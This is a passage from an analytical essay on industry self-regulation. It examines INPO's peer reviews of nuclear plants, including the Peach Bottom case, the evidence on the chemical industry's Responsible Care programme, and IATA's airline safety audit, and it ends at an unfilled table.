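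Earlier nuclear accidents suggest that the damage can cross borders. According to studies that Ferstl and colleagues review, shares in American nuclear utilities fell after Three Mile Island and again after Chernobyl, which happened under a different government. After Chernobyl, utilities that already had problems with the American regulator lost more than others. Investors seem to have blamed the whole industry, but its weaker members more. American utilities lost little after Fukushima, so foreign accidents may not always have this effect. An international association such as WANO may therefore find it harder than a national one to persuade its members that they share a reputation.

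### When competitors gain from a crash

Airlines compete for passengers more directly than nuclear operators compete for customers. After a crash, some passengers may switch airlines, while others may stop flying for a time. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated the two effects by measuring how far each airline's market overlapped with that of the airline that crashed. Switching should help the closest competitors most, while a drop in flying should hurt even airlines with no overlap. They found evidence of both effects.

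The number of deaths seems to determine which effect is larger. In *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013) found that competitors' shares fell after crashes that killed many people but rose after those that killed few. The shares of the airline that crashed fell further when more people died.

Airlines therefore share an interest in preventing the worst disasters, but they can profit from a competitor's smaller accidents. This gives them less reason to help a poorly run competitor, but they still have some, because nobody can know in advance whether a fault in that airline's maintenance or training will cause a small accident or a disaster.

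## Accounts from inside: how members are brought to comply

Share prices suggest that investors expect an accident at one nuclear operator to hurt the others, but prices do not show what operators do about that risk. INPO keeps its results for individual plants private, so outsiders depend largely on accounts from people who have run INPO or worked for the companies it inspects. INPO's most recent account of its own work, from January 2025, is part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the United States prepared for a treaty meeting in 2026.

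### The review cycle

In the United States, WANO peer-reviews plants every four years, and INPO makes its own visit halfway between reviews. Both use the same performance objectives, which cover 15 areas of a plant's work. The plants know the objectives in advance and help write them. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), who had run INPO until a few years earlier, compares the arrangement to an "open book quiz".

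The visitors start with the plant's data, and some may come early to watch a refuelling shutdown or another busy period. A peer review team usually has 18 to 25 members. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) reported that about a third of an INPO inspection team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and one or two more writing and discussing the report. INPO's visit at the two-year mark can be much smaller. The basic team has four people, and INPO adds more if the plant is doing badly.

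At the plant, the team watches people work and tests how control room crews handle simulated emergencies. It then presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. The team also tells the chief executive about impressions it cannot fully document, because these may point to problems that have not yet affected the plant's results.

The team gives the plant a single grade from 1 to 5. In 2007 INPO defined 1 as excellent and 5 as a level at which "the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced". Plants graded 3 or 4 might have leaders who set low standards, widespread equipment problems or staff who lacked basic skills. The grades developed from a meeting in 1983, when INPO gave each chief executive a set of indicators for each plant.

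The plant then tells INPO how it will correct each problem, and teams on later visits check whether it has. Since 2014 INPO has also monitored plants between visits. An INPO employee follows about six plants and sends their managers a summary twice a quarter. Members supply operating data every month and can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry. They must also report equipment failures and mistakes, and act on the recommendations INPO issues after the most important of these events.

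INPO uses this information to decide which plants need help. The best plants get only routine contact. Those that pose the most risk to the industry need a recovery plan, with assistance from INPO and other companies. If a plant struggles with a maintenance task, INPO will send someone from a plant that does it well. An INPO executive told Gallier in January 2026 that just under 70% of plants were in the category with the least contact, and that INPO wanted 90% there by 2030. INPO gives the most help to the plants that are doing worst, as a reputation collective would be expected to do.

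Under the confidentiality rules described in the NRC report, members must not pass INPO's reports to anyone outside the company or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and they should keep them out of lawsuits. INPO circulates lessons from its visits without naming the plant. It argues that staff would be less frank with inspectors if outsiders could use what they said.

### A closed meeting of chief executives

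Chief executives see each other's grades. The oil spill commission reported that at INPO's annual conference, its president takes the chief executives into a private room and reveals the grade of every site. At the time, there were 26 chief executives, responsible for 66 sites. About 40% of sites had a 1, between 40% and 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15%, or perhaps seven to ten sites, had a poor grade of 3 or 4.

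In the closed session, an executive whose plant is rated 4 must explain the rating on the spot. One chief executive said the session got the industry's most senior people "focused on the poor performer". At the conference dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates the plants rated 1 in front of everyone and does not mention the others. Joseph Rees had earlier described INPO's use of peer pressure in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of the institute.

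The commission insisted that the session was not meant to shame anyone. Executives with poor grades explained what they were doing about them, and others might offer to lend staff. But helping is hard to separate from shaming here, since an executive who has to accept a competitor's engineers in front of 25 others will probably feel some shame.

The meeting seems to have changed what chief executives paid attention to. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, ran dozens of power plants. He told Claims Journal (2010) that he was "always clear about what is going on" at his two nuclear reactors, but less clear about two of his coal-fired units.

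INPO's grades come from inspectors who have seen the plant, which makes them harder to dispute than the self-assessments that chemical companies submitted in Responsible Care's early years. Ellis adds that nuclear executives could be so open with each other partly because most utilities served their own regions and used nearly identical technology, so they had few commercial secrets to protect.

The commission's account is less independent than it looks. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that Ellis, then INPO's president, and Zack Pate, its chairman emeritus, testified to the commission in August 2010. The commission also wanted a model the oil industry could copy, which gave it a reason to emphasise INPO's successes.

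### Boards, insurers and the regulator

Embarrassment did not persuade everyone. In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011), Wallace, a former senior executive at the nuclear plant owner Constellation Energy, recalls that some members challenged INPO during its first five years. He says a group of senior executives responded by reviewing INPO's work and giving it more authority.

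Today, if a conversation between chief executives fails, INPO can take the matter to the company's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend the company's membership. It has also made companies appear before its own board, which consists mostly of chief executives from other utilities.

Suspension from INPO would be serious because it could put an owner's insurance at risk. Owners of American nuclear plants insure against damage at their sites through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It sees INPO's grades and charges lower premiums for plants with good ones. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally strict oversight. No owner had tried this by 2011, and the oil spill commission thought the insurer's board would soon discuss withdrawing cover from one that did.

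INPO membership is therefore voluntary in law but hard to avoid in practice. Ellis lists an "ultimatum" of mandatory membership among the reasons for INPO's success. Insurance also partly solves the problem described in the theory of collectives, that a dangerous firm can keep operating after it is expelled. A utility might keep its reactors running without INPO's advice, but would find that much harder without insurance.

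INPO cannot fine a company or close its plant, so its last resort is the NRC, which can. INPO expects a company to report its own breaches of federal rules, but if the company doesn't, INPO will make sure the NRC hears of them.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested all of these pressures. Its operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company, received its first serious warning in December 1984. The record survives because the company's president, Austin, sent the NRC a long letter that Pate, then president of INPO, had written to a committee of the company's board (Austin 1988).

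INPO's inspectors found in 1984 that performance was declining and that managers were unwilling to confront staff who fell short. The managers believed headquarters would overrule them if they were strict. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. The company's executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986 he travelled to Philadelphia to meet privately with the chief executive and the chief operating officer, after operators made an error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar errors had happened at other plants, but the company had not trained its operators to avoid them.

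The NRC's chairman also met the chief executive in November 1986 to express concern. INPO inspected the plant again that autumn, found some improvement and raised its grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigators later collected statements that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights in the control room. At least one witness said everyone in the room had once been asleep.

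The oil spill commission credited INPO's inspectors with reporting that operators were sleeping. In Pate's chronology, however, the sleeping first appears with the shutdown order, and he wrote that six General Electric engineers had reported it to the NRC. The utility had hired them to make its operators more professional, and they went to the NRC after the utility's managers failed to act. INPO had correctly identified weak supervision, but the engineers, who worked alongside the operators every day, seem to have exposed the worst lapses.

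The case also casts doubt on how much a bad grade could do by itself. Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving a 5, until the government closed it, although the commission wrote that a 5 triggers a shutdown. INPO may have become stricter later, partly because of this experience.

Even the shutdown did not immediately change the company's attitude. The company asked INPO for help, and INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery. The panel repeatedly told the executives that they were blaming the operators for failures at headquarters. INPO inspected the plant again in September 1987 and gave it another rating of 5. When the inspectors presented their findings from a visit to headquarters in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

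Pate wrote to the board's committee on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that nobody at headquarters appeared to have lost a job over it. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners, and the NRC.

Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January. He accepted responsibility on behalf of senior management but said the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, and by September the company had a new chief executive. The oil spill commission concluded that INPO had helped force out the company's leaders and that this had earned INPO respect across the industry.

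The Peach Bottom case supports the insiders' claim that an association can help remove a member's executives. But INPO had warned those executives privately for more than two years before the shutdown, with little effect. They left only after a federal order had closed their plant and INPO had asked them to share its criticism with outsiders. The case gives little reason to think that peer pressure would have worked without the NRC, though it might have eventually.

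### Did INPO make the difference?

Insiders usually support their account with figures. Wallace and Ellis both compare the 1980s with their own time, and report that output rose greatly and radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. The improvement has largely lasted, and by the end of 2024 the median plant could produce more than 93% of its possible output.

Every nuclear operator in the United States belonged to INPO throughout this period, so there are no American non-members to compare them with. Besides stricter NRC rules after Three Mile Island, other changes could have caused some of the improvement. From the 1990s, some states opened their electricity markets to competition, so owners there could no longer count on regulated prices to cover their costs and earned money only when their reactors ran. Ownership also became more concentrated, with INPO's membership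 falling from 27 companies in 2007 to 22 in 2025. A company with many reactors can move its best managers to its worst plant without help from an association.

Plants also had a good commercial reason to follow INPO's advice. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10m. INPO's annual budget is about $110m, or roughly $1.2m for each of the 95 operating American reactors, so membership would pay for itself if it prevented one shutdown per reactor every eight years. A utility might therefore follow INPO's advice even if it didn't care what other chief executives thought of it.

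Camacho also mentions that in 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a model to try to isolate INPO's effect on American reactors since its founding. They found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is better evidence than a comparison of two dates, but the result depends on what the researchers assumed the plants would have done without INPO. It also concerns reliability more than safety. Unexpected shutdowns are a warning sign, but a plant can run smoothly for years with a serious fault that nobody has noticed.

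INPO also credits some improvements to particular programmes. In 2016 it noticed that operators were making more basic errors. It made more than 20 visits over the next two years to plants that had contributed to the trend, and issued recommendations to the whole industry. Errors then fell. But plants chosen after an unusually bad period will often improve anyway, because the bad period was partly due to chance. INPO could have tested the effect of the visits by going to only half of the worst plants at first, though few safety organisations would be willing to delay visits to the other half.

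Official and public accounts of the same work can also differ in tone. INPO is trying to halve the number of "consequential events", the smaller failures that can lead to serious ones, from the 2021 level. INPO wrote in its January 2025 report that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later its executive told Gallier that the industry had beaten its target every year. Both statements may be true, but someone who read only the interview would think the task easier than INPO had found it.

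The figures do support the more limited claim that INPO distinguishes between plants the regulator treats alike. According to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026), the NRC placed 90 of the 95 reactors (about 95%) in its highest category. INPO put fewer than 70% of its plants in its best category. INPO's figure includes some foreign plants, and the two scales measure different things. Still, a manager whose plant satisfies the NRC may well learn from INPO that other plants are doing better.

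World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the oil spill commission's conclusion that the industry improved "in part" because of INPO. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but nobody has established how much INPO contributed. Even executives who say they dreaded the annual meeting and spent money because of it cannot know what they would have spent without INPO.

### Chlorine makers and tanker owners

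Euro Chlor, which represents European chlorine producers, the industry that Fauchart and Cowan studied, has handled weak members differently. In 2007 it tried to exclude firms that were free-riding on the others' efforts, but it later reversed this policy and helped the weak firms improve. The weakest-link theory would predict this change, since a careless producer outside the association can still have an accident that harms the rest of the industry.

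INTERTANKO, an association of independent tanker owners, shares its benchmarking results only with members. This gives owners a reason to join and lets members see how they compare without publicly embarrassing those that do badly. But owners outside the association, who may need the comparison most, do not get it. The practice combines the privacy of a reputation collective with the exclusive benefits of a club.

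Neither association had INPO's combination of a shared insurer and a single national regulator that could close a member's operations. Euro Chlor's members worked under many governments, and tanker owners can change the country where their ships are registered. INPO's methods may therefore be harder to copy than its supporters in other industries hope. Ellis himself thought so. He subtitled his talk "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" and noted that medicine, oil refining and oil exploration had all considered the idea.

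### New reactor companies and a changing regulator

The conditions that Ellis described are now weakening in nuclear power. Dozens of companies want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States. Many have never run a plant, and they compete with each other for investors and customers. Their designs differ, and each company wants to keep its design secret. INPO has had to sign confidentiality agreements with some of them before they would talk to it.

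INPO has adapted by admitting reactor designers to a programme for suppliers. In April 2026 Camacho counted 11 reactor companies in it. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more and was in early talks with another five. Oklo, one of the better-known start-ups, hoped to join within the year. But INPO inspects and grades members as operators of reactors, not as suppliers.

Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers tend to question any cost that does not directly add to their profits. They have not seen INPO's advice save money at a plant of their own, so they are more likely to regard it as red tape. INPO replies that nuclear companies share a reputation, so an accident at any new plant would hurt them all. That argument persuaded the utilities of 1979, which had just seen this happen. Start-up founders may find it less convincing, especially if they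 expect the public to see their small reactors as a different technology.

Some of the new companies may also fall outside the rules that support INPO. The Department of Energy, rather than the NRC, is authorising several test reactors under a pilot programme. INPO's executive told Gallier that INPO had not decided what role to play in that programme. Companies that apply for the NRC's standard licences will have to meet its training rule, and INPO is adjusting its accreditation process to suit them. Insurers may add to the pressure, since they consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

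The NRC is reducing its own oversight. A presidential order of May 2025 required it to revise its inspections to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". In a paper to the commissioners, NRC staff then proposed changes that would concentrate inspectors' time on the most important safety matters. INPO's executive said INPO's relationship with the NRC had not changed.

A good operator might lose little from fewer federal inspections, because INPO would still visit. The danger is another company like Philadelphia Electric, whose executives disregarded INPO until the NRC closed their plant. If the NRC becomes slower to notice such a company or less willing to act, INPO will have to rely more on insurers and on the opinion of other chief executives. A start-up that has not joined INPO would never have to face those executives.

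## Comparing members with non-members: the chemical industry

Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, but most American chemical companies never joined Responsible Care. In 1990 only about 130 of some 1,500 took part. Researchers can therefore compare members' plants with non-members' in the same years and under the same federal laws. Companies must also report toxic emissions and serious accidents to federal agencies, so researchers don't have to rely on the association's figures. Their main difficulty is that the companies that joined differed from those that stayed out (a selection effect).

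### A programme without required results

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, traces its origins to a few sulphuric acid producers who organised in 1872. Its original purpose, according to King and Lenox, was to protect members from harmful regulation. By the late 1990s it had about 180 members, which together made most of the industry's output.

The members ratified Responsible Care in October 1989, accepting ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency response and relations with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and "product stewardship", meaning responsibility for how suppliers and customers handle chemicals.

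The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and an association publication told them to move "at the pace that's right for them". At first they had no deadline. According to Nash, only the consultant who compiled the results knew how each company was doing.

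Outsiders found it hard to check on members. Members were supposed to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 member plants with nine questions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and that only 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

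The association gradually became stricter. In 1996 it told members to put every practice in place by the end of 1999, and it began giving a board committee the names of those that lagged. Board members and staff contacted these companies, some of which reportedly resigned under the pressure. From 1998 each company had to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the codes and send them the ranking. By that summer about half had also taken up the optional outside verification. But one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association says it never expelled anyone.

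### What competition law allows

Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, makes it risky for American associations to fine firms or organize boycotts against them. The chemical association's board is made up of chemical company executives, who could use safety as a pretext to raise a rival's costs or punish it for cutting prices. Expelling a firm is easier to defend, as long as the firm can do business without being a member.

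The association of chemical distributors, the companies that store and deliver chemicals, was willing to expel members. It launched its own code in 1991. Nash reports that it suspended several companies for missing the first self-assessment deadline in 1992. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their policies to an outside verifier, and it later expelled nine more that refused a site inspection. It did not publish their names.

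Competition law therefore cannot fully explain why the manufacturers expelled nobody. The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit the distributors they used, and many distributors were tired of a different audit for each manufacturer. A single audit could replace these if every manufacturer trusted it, but manufacturers would not trust it if distributors could refuse it and remain members.

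A manufacturer can also stop using a careless distributor. It makes that decision alone, so it avoids the legal problem of competitors acting together. A handful of the 16 medium-sized Responsible Care members interviewed said they had dropped a distributor this way. The manufacturers could not put the same pressure on each other.

### Did members cut their emissions faster?

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which industrial plants have reported their emissions since 1987. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, until 1996. To compare the plants, they adjusted the figures for toxicity, size and type of business.

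The inventory covers substances as different as phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon, and food colouring. King and Lenox weighted each chemical using the federal rules on accidental spills. These require a company to take emergency action after spilling one pound of a highly toxic substance such as arsenic, or 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. One pound of arsenic therefore counts as much in their totals as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

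Large plants emit more than small ones, and makers of artificial fibres emit more than makers of industrial gases. For each narrow branch of the industry in each year, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between this estimate and its actual emissions. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight. The result shows whether a company ran its plants more cleanly than others ran similar plants.

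Companies were more likely to join if they were large, specialised in chemicals or had well-known names. This fits the theory that the firms with the most to lose from a bad industry reputation will do the most to prevent one. But companies were also more likely to join if their plants were dirtier than similar plants elsewhere. A reputation collective would welcome such companies, but they might have joined only to shield themselves from criticism, so it matters whether they improved afterwards.

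King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than non-members. In estimates that pooled data from all the companies for 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly. The yearly gap was small, at about 6% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies' scores varied.

In pooled estimates, lasting differences between companies can look like an effect of the programme. King and Lenox therefore also used a "fixed-effects" model, which compares each company with itself at other times. With this model, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, the model estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. There were few of them, so it could easily miss an effect on companies that had belonged from the start.

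Including the years from 1987 to 1989, before the programme began, gave a clearer result. Non-members' emissions improved about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while members' improved only about 2 points faster. This difference remained significant with fixed effects. Members' slower improvement after 1990 was therefore not just a continuation of a slower rate from before the programme.

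Members may have had less room to improve by then, or they may have reported their early emissions more fully than non-members. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme might have drawn attention to companies outside it and pushed them to clean up. If so, the more Responsible Care helped the rest of the industry, the worse it would look in the comparison. This is a particular problem when testing a reputation collective, which is supposed to benefit every firm. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but we cannot tell how much of that the programme caused by comparing members with non-members.

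### Allowing for who joined

Selection could bias the result in either direction. The programme would look worse than it was if companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted help, and better than it was if they joined because they already planned to clean up.

Ideally, researchers would decide at random which companies joined. Economists who can't do that look for an instrumental variable, something that changes a company's chance of joining but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Suppose that such a factor makes companies 20 percentage points more likely to join and that average emissions are 2% lower where it is present. Because the factor affects emissions only through membership, the whole 2% must come from the fifth of companies that joined because of it, so joining cut their emissions by about 10%.

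*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, illustrates one of its instruments with Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join Responsible Care. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, although the pressure in New Jersey gave that plant no other reason to change its emissions. This instrument works only for companies with several plants. For the full sample, the study used whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

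*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Emissions at all plants were falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of that decline.

The finding that members did not cut pollution is more secure than the finding that they increased it. In the early version, which had 2,735 plants, the average effect on emissions per employee was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The instruments are also open to challenge. A company might have joined the association in the 1980s because its plants were hard to clean up and it wanted help opposing new rules. Its early membership would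 then predict high emissions for a reason unrelated to Responsible Care. The economists allowed for each plant's past pollution, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this bias.

The programme's estimated effect was more favourable at plants that had been dirtier to begin with, possibly because other members put pressure on them or showed them better methods. A reputation collective should produce this pattern. But the programme significantly lowered pollution per employee at only about 1% of members' plants.

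### Accidents at members' plants

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members had more of these accidents than non-members. A presentation of the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, gives yearly rates of 1.59 per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for non-members. But members' plants might have been more dangerous to begin with, so the economists had to estimate how many accidents those plants would have had without the programme.

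Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions that consisted of "hazardous air pollutants", a legal category subject to strict federal controls. A company with a high share had to make large cuts anyway, so joining Responsible Care would add little to its costs and bring good publicity. The economists argue that this share should not otherwise affect accidents. Equipment that burns or absorbs a gas before it escapes does not stop workers from falling or pressure from building up in a tank.

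The table gives their estimates for members' plants, as yearly accidents per 100 plants.

| Type of accident | Without the programme | With the programme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Leaks, fires, explosions and accidents involving breaches of rules related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (not significant) |

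The study's main result, a 69.3% reduction in accidents, comes from the first row. It is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually require. The estimates also can't all be right, because the accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, yet their estimated rate without the programme is higher (6.70 compared with 4.31). The economists estimated each row separately, and each figure has a wide margin of error. The first row also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants actually had. A hidden difference that large is possible, but this instrument doesn't provide enough evidence for it.

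The researchers also used a simpler method, matching. They estimated each plant's probability of belonging to the programme from recorded characteristics such as its size and branch of industry, then compared members' and non-members' plants with similar probabilities. By this estimate, membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. That would be a reduction of roughly 30%, from 2.25 to the members' actual rate of 1.59.

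Matching cannot account for facts missing from the data. If members ran riskier chemical reactions and nobody recorded this, matching would compare their plants with safer ones and understate the benefit of membership. If unusually careful managers were more likely to join, matching would overstate the benefit. An instrumental variable can correct for both problems, but only if it has no connection with accidents except through membership. That is debatable here, because a company might comply with the pollution rules by replacing a flammable solvent, which would also prevent fires. Instrumental-variable estimates are also usually less precise, because they use only part of the variation in membership. The matching estimate is a more cautious guide to the size of the effect.

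Later data don't confirm either estimate. In 2014, Li and colleagues applied a model similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years or that other companies later caught up. The earlier result may also be partly due to chance or a weak instrument. When Li and colleagues modelled which companies joined, the share of hazardous air pollutants made no significant difference.

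### Outside auditors after 2005

By 2002 the association recognised that federal regulation had caught up with Responsible Care. Outside support had fallen, and companies were starting to distance themselves from the programme. In June of that year the association approved a requirement for members to have their management systems independently certified from 2005. They had to finish the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. They could choose between Responsible Care's own management system and RC14001, which combines it with the international environmental standard ISO 14001.

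This let researchers test whether the lack of outside checks had been the programme's main weakness. They compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at non-members' plants, a method called "difference-in-differences". It removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two groups and of any trend that affected both equally.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied this method to data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents, whether or not they accounted for the companies' choice to join.

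Serious accidents are so rare that certification could have made a considerable difference without it showing up in the data. The 2014 version had a somewhat different sample of 1,460 plants, which had 150 accidents in 16 years, only 55 of them at members' plants. Its main estimate was consistent with anything from about 0.4 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year to 0.6 more. Members averaged about 0.8, so certification might have halved their accidents or made them much more common. The researchers also had to assume who belonged to the association between 2002 and 2004, because it refused to tell them despite "repeated phone calls and emails".

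Emissions provide more information, since plants report them every year. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants over the same period and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. In 2014, Li and colleagues cited a preliminary result from this project that emissions fell, and concluded that auditors might help where a programme was failing, as Responsible Care was on pollution, even if they added nothing where it already worked. The published study does not support that conclusion.

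The American Chemistry Council describes its members as "4x safer" than manufacturing as a whole and "3x safer" than the chemical business overall in *Responsible Care® Metrics Illustrate Meaningful Industry Progress* (2024). These are simple ratios of safety rates, so they do not separate the programme's effect from differences in the companies that join it. The academic studies counted only serious accidents, and members had more of those than non-members before any adjustment.

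### What ISO 14001 suggests about certification clubs

Outside audits seem to have achieved more in ISO 14001, the certification club in which Potoski and Prakash found better compliance with air-pollution law. According to Li and colleagues, later work by Potoski and Prakash and a 2006 study by Michael Toffel found that certified plants also improved their environmental performance. Toffel found a greater benefit among early adopters. But King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak concluded in 2005 that certification was evidence of a management system, not of a fall in emissions.

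ISO 14001 might have worked better partly because customers cared about it. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that they would require their direct suppliers to have the certificate, so a plant without one could lose an important customer. Early Responsible Care offered customers little they could trust. The chemical association tried to convince carmakers that the programme was at least as good as ISO 14001, but Nash reports that Ford remained sceptical and wanted an independent auditor.

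The studies also measured the effects of different kinds of certification. Plants choose whether to seek an ISO certificate, and managers who seek one may already be planning to improve. Potoski and Prakash tried to allow for this, but their result could still include some of that effect. Responsible Care, by contrast, imposed certification on companies that had joined years earlier, some of which may have wanted only to keep their membership. The ISO results are evidence that a club can work for firms that want its certificate, but weaker evidence of what would happen if an association required its most reluctant members to get one.

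### Why accidents might fall when emissions did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by the costs and benefits of each improvement to a company. An accident can lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, so preventing one saves money. Managers can often prevent accidents by paying more attention to safety, and workers have an obvious interest in cooperating. But cutting emissions usually requires new equipment, and many of the emissions were legal, so a company might gain nothing from the expense.

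Responsible Care may have helped by getting the attention of chief executives. They had to sign their company's yearly report, and executives of leading firms pressed those of lagging firms at quarterly regional meetings. If this explanation is right, the programme mainly persuaded companies to do what was already in their own interest.

Shared reputation could also explain this pattern. In the years after Bhopal, ordinary accidents at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, but routine emissions attract less attention. The federal government also publishes emissions figures for each plant, which makes it easier to blame the company responsible. Members would therefore have more reason to press each other about accidents than about pollution.

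Under the two explanations, different kinds of accidents should have fallen most. A company that cares only about its own costs will try to prevent any expensive accident, while an industry protecting its reputation will care most about accidents that alarm the public. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found no significant reduction in fatal accidents, which attract the most attention, but they had only about 100 to study and could have missed a real reduction.

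The interviews with 16 members give some support to the reputation explanation, because the programme had its most consistent effects where outsiders could see them. Nash reports that nearly all the companies had involved their employees more in local community relations, and many interviewees called this the whole purpose of Responsible Care. All 16 had begun to audit the companies that transported their chemicals. Changes inside the plants varied much more, and some companies had done little except write down what they already did.

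Those effects differ from helping the weakest firms, the feature that distinguishes a reputation collective. The association began contacting slow members and offering them help in the late 1990s, but the accident studies have data only on which companies belonged, not on which received help. Their estimates would be the same whether strong members had sent engineers to dangerous plants or each company had taken more care of its own plants.

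## An association's own statistics: the airline safety audit

Researchers could check Responsible Care against outside data because chemical companies must report their emissions and accidents to the American government. The usual evidence for IATA's airline safety audit, IOSA, instead comes from IATA itself. IATA publishes accident rates for airlines on and off the IOSA registry, and the rates are much lower for registered airlines. IATA also runs the audit and promotes it to governments, so it has an interest in how people interpret those figures.

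### From audit to registry

Airlines wanted a common audit partly to save money, because one audit that everybody trusted could replace many overlapping ones. In the 1990s, an airline usually audited a partner before selling seats on the partner's flights, an arrangement called codesharing. Mills (2016), in *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance*, cites an IATA estimate that overlapping audits cost airlines more than $3 billion that decade.

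The auditors work from a manual that now contains 916 standards, according to IATA (2026). The standards cover eight areas, including flight operations, maintenance, cargo and security. *IATA Operational Safety Audit*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, traces the standards to ICAO's rules, European and American regulations, and industry practice. An airline must show that it has written down each required procedure and that its staff follow it.

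In 2009 an audit took at least five auditors five days. When an airline fails to meet a standard, the auditors record a "finding". The airline draws up a plan to correct the problem, and the auditors check the correction. IATA adds the airline to the registry only after the airline has closed every finding. Registration has traditionally lasted two years, after which the airline needs a new audit. IATA's *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024) also provides for extra audits, suspension, removal and reinstatement.

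Anyone can look up whether an airline is registered, but passengers cannot tell from this whether it had to correct dozens of problems or none. Other airlines and regulators need the airline's permission to read its audit report. IATA's online platform handled about 6,000 requests for reports in 2025.

For most of IOSA's history, airlines hired outside firms accredited by IATA, and these firms checked every airline in much the same way. In 2022 IATA began to change both practices. Auditors now choose which standards to check based on the risks of each airline's operations, and they assess how well its safety systems work as well as whether it has them. IATA (2022) also announced that it would gradually bring the auditing in-house. By 2025 IATA-trained auditors were carrying out every renewal audit by the new method.

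The 229 risk-based audits of 2025 found, on average, twice as many failures as conventional audits, although they covered fewer standards. Part of the increase probably came from auditors looking where problems were likely, but the increase also suggests that the older audits missed many problems. Most of the safety record that IATA attributes to IOSA dates from the years of those older audits.

### The membership test of 2006–08

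IOSA began as a voluntary programme, and IATA completed only 39 audits in 2004. IATA then made the audit a condition of membership, with three deadlines. IATA (2009) gives the number of airlines that left at each stage.

| Deadline | Requirement | Expelled | Resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
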